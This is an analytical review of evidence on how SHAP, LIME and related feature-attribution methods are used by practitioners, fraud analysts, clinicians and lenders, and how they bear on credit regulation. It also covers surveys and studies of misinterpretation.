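In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), experts reviewed explanations of recommended machine settings that included attribution scores. They skipped the breakdown of scores and went straight to the recommendation. A reviewer with no background in SHAP found the section on SHAP values unclear. The developers removed the raw values, put a one-sentence recommendation first and rounded the figures, so that 166.8 bar became 165 bar. These changes make the explanation easier to act on, but they also make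 it harder to check where it came from.

### What changed after 2020

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. In studies published before 2022, individuals often improvised ways to explain models, without guidance or support. Studies since 2023 describe companies that set explicit goals for explainability, audit their models' transparency and assign people to design explanations. More practitioners now adapt SHAP and LIME, for instance to highlight the features that matter most to a particular audience.

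The change is uneven. In the interviews by Habiba and colleagues described above, most of them with people at German companies, a majority of interviewees had no standard practices for explanation. The review, however, cites a 2025 paper by Habiba and co-workers as evidence that German companies have formal requirements and practices, so it may be that some companies require explanations without having decided how to produce them.

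Most of the evidence for change also compares different people at different times, so the apparent change may only mean that companies with established practices became easier for researchers to find. One study in the review avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, but AI ethics is a wider subject than explanation, and the finding does not show whether anyone understood models better.

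Kaur and co-workers found misreading and over-trust in 2020, and Deng and colleagues still find both in studies from 2023 to 2025. Technical staff often lack training in presenting SHAP or LIME results to designers, managers and compliance staff. Companies now involve users more often in testing AI products, but usually only once the main features are complete, and through intermediaries such as user researchers. The main finding from 2020 therefore still seems broadly right. Companies have become better organised at producing explanations, but mostly for their own staff and professional clients.

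### How far to trust the accounts

Most of the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues describe belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI and employed several of the researchers. Its members were probably more interested in explanation than other organisations were, so the interviews are a poor guide to how common explanations were in 2020. But they strengthen the main finding that organisations rarely showed explanations to the people affected, because organisations with less interest in explanation are unlikely to have done so more often.

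Commercial interests are a more serious concern for the findings about needs. Fiddler Labs, which sells tools for explaining and monitoring models, led the interviews with data scientists who did not yet use such tools. One question was whether explainability would help with the problems they had just described. This question encourages a yes, and a researcher with nothing to sell might have asked what else could help. A Fiddler employee who co-wrote the paper had also co-invented Integrated Gradients, which Organisation A used, and two other authors had developed the method behind another company's explanations. These connections probably gave the researchers access and technical understanding, and the paper reports the methods' failures openly, so the connections do not discredit it. But they could have affected which problems seemed to need an explanation tool.

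The later studies have similar limits. Hong and colleagues began with people they knew in industry and asked them to suggest others, and Habiba and colleagues recruited similarly. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15, who may have had stronger views than the others. Mević works for Infineon as well as a university, which may have made colleagues more open or more careful with her. Most of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues included participants from the United States, and only nine included any from Asia.

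None of these interview studies checked what people said against records of what they did, and people can be wrong about how they use explanations. In the 2020 experiment, the data scientists who missed most of the planted errors were still confident that they understood the plots. A risk analyst may sincerely say that she reviews Shapley values before every launch when she only glances at the top three features and approves the model.

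Observing people at work could reveal this, but few studies do it. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, three involved watching and questioning people as they worked, and two used controlled experiments. Companies may already have much of the missing evidence in their systems. A bank could record how often loan officers open an explanation, how long they look at it and whether they then override the model. By introducing explanations in randomly chosen branches first, it could also test whether they change the officers' decisions.

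## Studies of the people who receive explanations

Fraud analysts, doctors and loan applicants receive attributions for models that other people built. Researchers can test whether attributions help professionals decide by giving them similar cases with and without attributions and comparing the results. Jesus, Bento and colleagues did this in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) with three professional fraud analysts who reviewed payments to an online retailer.

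### Fraud analysts with and without attributions

The retailer's model, a type of random forest, gives every payment a risk score, and people review the payments whose scores are inconclusive. In the first stage of the experiment, the analysts saw only the details of each payment. In the second they also saw the model's score, and in the third an explanation of the score was added. The explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, with features that raised the risk score in red and those that lowered it in green. TreeInterpreter follows a case through each decision tree and credits the feature at each split with the change in the prediction. Half of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent.

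| Information shown | Payments | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |

The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, without help from the model. Adding the model's score cut their time by a quarter, but their accuracy fell almost to chance. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points higher with explanations than with the score alone. The paper's abstract presents this as an improvement, but none of the differences was statistically significant. All the analysts also went through the three stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

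The analysts rated TreeInterpreter most positively, but they were less accurate when using it than when using either of the other two methods. LIME was the least popular, probably because its explanations varied so little, with one feature appearing in 90 per cent of them.

### The same analysts, a different result

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and analysts, but made it more like the analysts' normal work. Only 15 per cent of the payments were fraudulent, the actual rate among reviewed payments. Analysts could escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they can in their jobs. Each condition had 500 payments. Two new conditions used fake explanations, one with randomly chosen features and the other with irrelevant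 ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

The researchers also measured the cost of mistakes. They assumed that a legitimate $100 order is worth $400 to the retailer, including the customer's future business. Blocking it costs only $80 on average, because the customer may pay another way and come back. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300. The first column of results in the table gives the total loss from mistakes as a percentage of the value of all legitimate orders.

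| Information shown | Value lost | Seconds per decision | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
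| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

This time the score made the analysts more accurate and faster. About 22 of the 28 seconds it saved came from fewer escalations, because the researchers counted each escalation as ten minutes of extra work. The loss hardly changed because the errors the analysts avoided were mainly blocked legitimate orders, which add less to the loss than other errors.

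Adding attributions to the score brought no measurable benefit. Losses were slightly but not significantly higher with all three methods, and decisions took significantly longer with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. Fake explanations led to much the same decisions as real ones, although the analysts noticed the difference, as shown by their far lower ratings of the available information when the explanations were fake.

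Real attributions also made the analysts more confident. They were sure of their decision 24 per cent of the time with the score alone, 27 per cent with TreeSHAP, 33 per cent with TreeInterpreter and 36 per cent with LIME. A company that asked its analysts which tool they wanted might therefore choose LIME, which had the highest losses in this experiment.

Accuracy is a poor measure of success in this job. Someone who approved every payment would be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders were the same size on average, that person would lose about 13 per cent of the value, more than the analysts did in any condition.

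The two experiments also had different results for the score, which lowered accuracy in the first and raised it in the second. The most likely reason is the proportion of fraud. Analysts who are used to seeing little fraud will approve too many payments when half are fraudulent, and a score that leads them to approve more makes this worse. The second experiment is the better guide to the analysts' real work, but it does not prove that attributions are useless. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the fall in fraud caught from 49 to 38 per cent with TreeSHAP is a difference of about eight payments. The analysts also saw TreeSHAP first and the fake explanations last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations.

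In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the explanations did point them to parts of the data. They suggested rearranging the screen around the relevant details so they would not have to read the whole record.

### Other professionals

Attributions can also make decisions worse. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment at a public employment service, where counsellors used a model's estimate of each candidate's risk of long-term unemployment. One group also received SHAP explanations, and made worse decisions when the explanation included a feature whose role conflicted with their prior beliefs. Wan and colleagues argue that such a feature draws attention away from other relevant information. For instance, a counsellor who doubts that age matters might dwell on its score and overlook a gap in the candidate's qualifications.

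Studies of image inspection have produced more encouraging results. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) compared people who saw only an AI's predictions with people who also saw heatmaps, in one manufacturing task and one medical task. The heatmaps improved performance. In the manufacturing experiment, workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 assessments. A worker can look at the highlighted spot on a product and see at once whether it is defective, whereas a fraud analyst who learns that an address raised the risk score still has to find out why.

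An experiment on explanations needs a group that sees only the model's prediction, because otherwise the prediction itself may account for any benefit. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier study by Lundberg and colleagues for lacking such a group. In that study, five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than without either, but they never saw the predictions alone.

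People may avoid explanations that would change their decisions. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve real loans of $10,000 with the help of an AI's risk predictions. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these were presented as purely financial, which suggests that they preferred not to know about the discrimination. If a bank ties staff pay to loan performance, few staff could therefore end up opening the attributions it provides.

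Instructions may also matter. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. The experiment tested this encouragement, so its result is not evidence for attributions, but a bank could test this cheap alternative alongside them.

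### Clinicians and predictive alerts

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care. The researchers showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate and lists three main factors behind each warning. The clinicians saw explanations from two methods for each of two patients. For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm first, and the other did not list it. For the second, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

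These disagreements did not worry the clinicians much, as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and different explanations could lead to the same examination. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was poor. This is a sensible response to a warning, but it would not work for a decision that relies on the explanation, such as which treatment to give.

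The researchers chose both alerts in the study because they were correct, so the interviews cannot show what clinicians would do if a false alarm came with a convincing explanation. Clinicians who express tolerance in an interview may also decide differently during a busy shift.

Twelve of the 14 clinicians said they would trust an explanation more if it matched their own reasoning. Trusting explanations for this reason carries the same risk as using expert intuition to judge attributions. Four said that a plausible explanation could also challenge their view. The clinicians thought that junior staff would need explanations most, and that anyone would need them less after a tool had proved reliable. None of the 14 had used an AI-based support tool at work, so they were predicting their own behaviour.

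Other clinicians have been enthusiastic about SHAP without always knowing what it measures. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals praised the bars and colours of SHAP plots and found them quick to read. One approved because the top feature was the one they would have guessed, and another said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A short explanation usually cleared up confusion about the axes. The study recorded opinions, which can improve without any improvement in treatment.

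*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of research in hospitals, found that staff preferred risks to be shown as whole-number percentages and were confused by decimals, negative values and figures that did not add up to 100 per cent. Raw SHAP values usually have all three properties.

Clinicians interviewed by Rahman and colleagues asked for trends in vital signs, the patient's history and the model's level of certainty. An attribution contains none of these, although a screen could show them next to it.

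### Legal experts and a refused loan

There is less evidence about the people affected by a decision, partly because organisations have seldom shown them attributions. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to judge explanations on a customer's behalf. The experts imagined advising a bank that had refused someone a loan because a random forest rated the person as high-risk, and assessed whether the explanations would satisfy the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law.

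The researchers invited about 30 experts, and nine completed the questionnaire. They also held six interviews. All nine saw a global SHAP plot, and each saw two of three local explanations: a SHAP plot, a set of changed applications that the model would have approved (from the DiCE method), or a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for a different result (from the LORE method).

| Explanation | Experts | Could an average customer understand it? | Could the customer use it to contest the decision? | Could the customer check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
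|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | Mostly no | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly split | Evenly split | Clearly no |
| DiCE | 6 | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Evenly split | No or unsure | Views varied |

The global plot did worst, mainly because it contained nothing about the customer. One expert also suspected it was misleading, because it seemed to suggest that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve the chance of a loan. The experts found the local SHAP plot more useful but still confusing, and several wanted plain text instead. One pointed out that customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, since they could at least use it to see where to ask further questions.

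Each expert judged explanations for two customers, one correctly rated high-risk and one rated high-risk by mistake. The experts' answers hardly differed between the two. The second customer had much more reason to contest the refusal, so an explanation that helped people find mistakes should have been more useful in that case.

Nine experts are too few for the percentages behind these verdicts to mean much, and their opinions do not determine what the law requires. State and colleagues do not conclude that any of the methods complies with the GDPR. The study is still useful because it distinguishes between understanding a decision, challenging it and checking whether it was lawful, all of which a customer might want to do. An attribution may help a customer challenge a decision without showing whether it was lawful. For example, a score of zero for sex would not rule out discrimination through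 a related feature.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people who are refused credit to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. A lender cannot simply cite its internal policies or an insufficient credit score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough.

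Feature attribution suits this duty well, because the lender can rank the features that lowered an applicant's estimate and name the top few. Interventional Shapley values are safer here than conditional ones, which can lead the lender to name a feature that the model never used.

The lender also has to choose a baseline. For credit-scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable comparisons, one with all applicants and one with those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 10 for payment history. If all applicants average 30 and 25, she falls short by 10 points on income and 15 on payment history, so payment history is the main reason. If those who only just passed average 32 and 18, she falls short by 12 and 8, so income is the main reason. Because both reasons are legitimate, it is especially important that the lender use the same comparison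 for everyone.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) used data on credit-card defaults in Taiwan and found that the strongest and weakest features kept stable SHAP rankings across models, while the rankings of those in the middle varied widely. It warns against relying on unstable features in notices to customers. However, a notice explains a decision made by one model, so errors in estimating that model's scores are a more direct problem. If two runs of LIME or KernelSHAP on the same application produce different reasons, the lender cannot be confident that either list is accurate.

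A list of attributions can therefore meet this duty if the lender chooses the method carefully and checks the main reasons against the model. The list would not show the applicant how to get a loan next time, but Regulation B does not require that.

### The European Union's duties

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a broader duty in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so she had little chance of guessing why she was refused.

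The Court ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release summarising the judgment, adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. If the company claims the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

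An attribution can help show which data the company used, but the company would also need to list every input, because a feature that matches the baseline can score zero even if the model relies on it.

To explain how it used the data, the company would also have to state the baseline, the units and the threshold for passing. Without these, a score of −0.3 for "previous addresses" could be as hard to understand as the algorithm itself. Even with them, the scores do not describe interactions between features, and they cover only the model, whereas the Court asked for an explanation of the procedure.

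Attributions are the wrong tool for showing how different data would change a decision, as the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues implies. The company can instead run the model again with altered data and report, for example, that the customer would have passed with one fewer missed payment. This is close to what DiCE does, and a small majority of the legal experts thought DiCE would help a customer contest a decision. The study began before the ruling, so the experts were not simply repeating the Court's view.

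Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to ask for an explanation of some decisions that organisations make using the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. The creditworthiness category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so it would not cover a model like the one in the experiments with fraud analysts.

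Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on the article should check the current timetable.

An attribution can help explain the "main elements" of a decision if the model's output largely determined it, but it cannot explain the system's role. Suppose a loan officer sees an estimate of 40 per cent, reads the application and refuses the loan. The attribution shows how income and debt affected the estimate, but not whether the officer relied on it, ignored it or had already decided. In the second fraud experiment, analysts made similar decisions whether the explanations were real or fake, so a bank should not assume that the features on an officer's screen were the officer's reasons. To explain the decision, the bank would have to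 ask the officer to record those reasons at the time.

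## Surveys of practitioners and reviews of published work

The interviews and experiments described so far involved few people, so they give little idea of how common attribution is. Surveys of firms can measure that, and reviews of published papers can show how researchers use the scores in their own work.

### How many financial firms use attribution

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 banks, insurers and other financial firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Three-quarters of the firms used AI. Of these, 81 per cent used some explanation method, 72 per cent feature importance and 64 per cent SHAP. More than half used at least three methods.

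If 64 per cent refers to all the firms using AI, about 57 firms used SHAP. Financial firms face closer scrutiny of their models than most companies do, so the share is probably lower in other industries. The figure for feature importance is harder to interpret because the survey describes feature importance as a general ranking of features, which may include methods that cannot explain a single prediction.

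The survey also counted firms rather than models, so a bank that once ran SHAP on a fraud model counts the same as one that explains every credit decision. This matters most for the largest banks, which typically had 40 or 50 uses of AI each.

Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46 per cent reported a partial understanding of it and 34 per cent, or about 34 firms, a complete one. At least 20 or so firms must therefore have used SHAP without claiming complete understanding. The main reason firms gave for incomplete understanding was that they had bought models from outside suppliers. The survey did not test these self-assessments.

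In October 2026, the two regulators published a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that adoption of AI had reached 86 per cent. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that 80 per cent of respondents had deployed AI agents and that 53 per cent of the AI systems they considered most important came from outside suppliers. Only 24 per cent said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire.

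These changes could make the 2024 figure for SHAP a poor guide to how much of a firm's AI it explains. In 2024 gradient-boosted trees were the most common models, with 32 per cent of all uses, and TreeSHAP explains those quickly. AI agents usually run on language models, for which Shapley values are slow to compute and the output to explain is harder to define. A supplier may also limit customers to fewer runs of its model than Shapley values require. As many firms as before could therefore use SHAP, but for a smaller share of their systems.

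### How practitioners choose and check their methods

*Position*, which argues that research on explanation needs better foundations, surveyed individuals instead of firms and received 43 responses. Nine people had used only models they could read directly, which left 34 who had used post hoc explanations. Of these, 24 worked in academia and six in industry, so the results mostly describe researchers.

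Feature attribution was the most popular kind of explanation. Twenty-four of the 34 respondents (70.6 per cent) had used it in a recent project, and they named 16 techniques. When asked why they had picked a particular method, respondents could give several reasons; 52.9 per cent said that it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1 per cent that it was popular. Only 29.4 per cent mentioned rigorous research and testing, though a method chosen for convenience can still be a good one.

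The survey also asked how people had checked that their explanations were correct. They could choose more than one answer.

| Check | People (of 34) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the explanation with expert knowledge | 15 | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative measure | 12 | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 4 | 11.8% |
| None, but the explanation matched expectations | 5 | 14.7% |
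| None, and unsure whether it was correct | 3 | 8.8% |

Eight people, or 23.5 per cent (the last two rows combined), did not test their explanations or assumed they were right. With so few respondents, the true share could be anywhere from about 12 to 40 per cent even if the sample were random.

The share who never tested faithfulness is probably higher than 23.5 per cent. Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge or running a user study does not test it against the model, but someone who did only these things would still count as having checked.

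Still, 26 of the 34 respondents (76.5 per cent) said that explanations had helped with their goals, 15 of them significantly and 11 moderately. Fifteen of the 34 said that they had not known how to check an explanation's quality, so at least seven people found explanations helpful without knowing how to check them.

Whether these people were wrong depends partly on what they wanted the explanations for. An attribution that helps a developer find a bug is useful even if she never measured its faithfulness. But 58.8 per cent of respondents wanted explanations to increase trust, and a wrong explanation can increase trust as well as a right one can. The survey didn't measure the quality of the explanations or how well people understood them. Kaur and colleagues did measure understanding, and found that few people could say what the axes of a SHAP plot represented.

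Self-selection may have raised the satisfaction figure further, as *Position* acknowledges, because people who found explanations useful were probably more willing to answer. The nine people who used only readable models were even more positive, with seven reporting significant help and two moderate help. They also had no separate explanation to check, since a readable model is its own explanation. However, nine people working on different projects are too few for a fair comparison.

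Only three of the 34 respondents wanted explanations for regulatory compliance. Most respondents were academics, so this shows little about banks or insurers.

### What researchers publish

*Position* also reviewed 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine learning conferences. It dates them to 2023 and 2024, though its results table includes one conference from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do.

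By this count, 77 per cent of the papers mainly proposed a new method. Only 11 per cent formally defined what they meant by explainability or interpretability. User studies appeared in 11 per cent and tests of faithfulness in 56 per cent. Feature attribution was the main subject of 18 per cent, while 31 per cent concerned explanations based on concepts, which describe a model's workings in terms such as "striped" or "has wheels", and 19 per cent concerned mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations.

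To check the automated answers, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with Gemini on 22 (88 per cent). This was a small sample from more than 12,000 answers, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 96 per cent. Errors matter most for the small percentages. If Gemini wrongly answered yes for one in ten papers without a user study, it would find user studies in about 10 per cent of papers even if none had one. Errors at this rate could not explain the gap between 77 and 11 per cent, but the exact figure of 11 per cent is less certain.

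The result also depends on the choice of conferences. The same procedure found user studies in nearly 20 per cent of relevant papers at a computer vision conference and a language processing conference in 2025. The review left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common.

The two halves of *Position* suggest a mismatch between what people need and what researchers produce. Eight of the 34 respondents did not know which method to choose and nine were unsure how to set its parameters, while most papers introduced another method. Researchers at these conferences also now write more about other kinds of explanation, although most respondents still used attribution.

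*Position* concludes that researchers should prioritise definitions and evaluation. To the objection that deep learning advanced through trial and error, with theory following later, it replies that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in predictive accuracy, and that research on explanation has no equivalent. This reply is convincing for attribution, where a method can rank first on one measure of faithfulness and last on another.

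### Claims about the world in business research

Twenty of the 34 respondents wanted to use explanations to understand patterns in their data. People with this goal may treat a statement about the model as one about the world. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined how often business researchers do this. The current version of their review covers 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME, from a search that ran to January 2026. Of these papers, 94 per cent used SHAP.

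They define misuse as treating an attribution as evidence about the real outcome instead of the model's prediction. Suppose a phone company trains a model to predict which customers will leave, and price gets high SHAP values. A researcher can properly write that high prices raise the predicted risk of leaving. If SHAP is the only evidence, it would be misuse to write that high prices drive customers away, or even that they are associated with more departures, because both are claims about what customers actually do.

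The rule for counting a paper was stricter than the definition. A paper counted only if it met four conditions:

- It did not say that its interpretation was limited to the model, or warn readers against going further.
- GPT-5.2, a language model, found passages that made claims about the real outcome.
- GPT-5.2 also found recommendations to managers or policymakers that came directly from the attributions.
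- The paper received a severity rating of 4.

No paper could meet the last condition as printed, because the scale given to GPT-5.2 stops at 3. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, but it prevents anyone from repeating the classification exactly. People also labelled the papers, and the researchers reread those where the human and automated labels differed.

Of the 181 papers, 77 (42.5 per cent) misused the methods. The rate was much lower in leading journals, at nine of 56 papers (16.1 per cent), which implies a rate of 54 per cent among the other 125. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of journals. Because Wang and colleagues searched the leading journals separately to make sure of including them, it is not an estimate for business research as a whole. The lower rate in leading journals also does not show that their authors understand SHAP better, since a single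 cautionary sentence, perhaps added at a reviewer's request, was enough to keep a paper from being counted as misuse.

A misused attribution can still lead to a true conclusion. For example, high prices may well drive customers away, regardless of the SHAP values. The harm from such misuse depends on how often attributions happen to match the real relationships.

### When attributions match real relationships

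Wang and colleagues tested this on 81 artificial datasets for which they had written the true formula. Each had 5,000 cases and 10 to 30 features. The datasets also differed in how many squared terms and interactions the formula contained and how strongly two of the features were correlated. For each dataset, the researchers searched for the most accurate model they could train and explained it with SHAP and LIME.

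They scored the explanations in two ways. The direction score is the share of cases in which changing a feature moves the explanation and the true outcome the same way. For instance, if a higher income raises the true chance of repayment, income's SHAP value should also rise. The strength score is the rank correlation between the feature ranking from explaining the trained model and the ranking from explaining the true formula with the same method.

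Both scores were high on average, and SHAP did better than LIME. But on the worst datasets, SHAP's score for strength fell to about 0.5, and so did LIME's score for direction, which is no better than chance. Researchers with real data do not know the true formula, so they cannot tell whether their dataset is one of the bad cases.

More accurate models gave better explanations. Among models with accuracies between 70 and 90 per cent, each extra five percentage points of accuracy was associated with a rise of about 0.10 in SHAP's score for direction. But high accuracy did not guarantee consistent explanations. In one dataset with 20 features, the ten best models had accuracies within three percentage points of each other, yet the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Caraker and colleagues found the same kind of instability when they retrained models on public datasets.

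Correlation between features did more damage than any other property of the data, even though only one pair of features was correlated in each dataset. Cickovic and Serafino (2026) tried a harder and more realistic case in *Explainability in machine learning*. They work at the Bank of England but were giving their own views. They generated 50,000 cases with 50 features, many of them mildly correlated (the median correlation was about 0.20, ignoring signs), and made the outcome a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They explained four kinds of model with four methods, including SHAP and LIME, and repeated the whole exercise 500 times.

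When the features were independent, the methods' rankings matched the true weights almost perfectly. When the features were correlated, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Features among the three most important sometimes ranked outside the top ten.

Cickovic and Serafino's experiment is good evidence that a SHAP ranking can be a poor guide to real relationships, at levels of correlation that are ordinary in financial data. It does not establish their conclusion that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour, because they compared the rankings with the weights that generated the data, not with what each model had learned. They confuse the model with the real relationships, as does the business research that misuses attributions. If a random forest relied on loan size as a stand-in for the monthly repayment, a correct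 attribution would rank loan size highly and would do badly in this test.

A perfect strength score, as used by Wang and colleagues, means that SHAP ranks the features in the same order for the trained model and the true formula, but it does not show that average absolute SHAP values are the right measure of importance.

### A warning sign that analysts can compute

An analyst who does not know the true formula can still train several equally accurate models and compare their explanations. Wang and colleagues tested whether agreement among the ten best models for each dataset was correlated with better explanations. The table gives the correlations across datasets.

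| What the models agreed on | SHAP, direction | SHAP, strength | LIME, direction | LIME, strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of features | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

When the models ranked the features similarly, the ranking was usually close to the true one. Agreement on predictions was almost useless for judging whether the ranking was accurate. Neither kind of agreement helped much in judging whether the explanations had the direction of a feature's effect right, so an analyst who wants to know whether higher prices help or hurt needs other evidence.

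Disagreement between models is a stronger reason for doubt than agreement is for confidence, because models trained on the same data can share a mistake. This can happen, for example, if nobody recorded an important cause and all the models rely on the same substitute for it. The artificial datasets could not reveal this problem because they included every feature in the true formula.

Averaging explanations over the ten models did not remove the problem, and the paper gives conflicting results for its effect on SHAP's score for direction. The score improved according to the main text but became significantly worse according to the appendix.

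Wang and colleagues recommend using attributions to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with other methods. They cite Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that might predict which restaurants would survive. Zhang and Luo then estimated the effects of those features with causal forests, a method designed to estimate what would happen if a feature changed.
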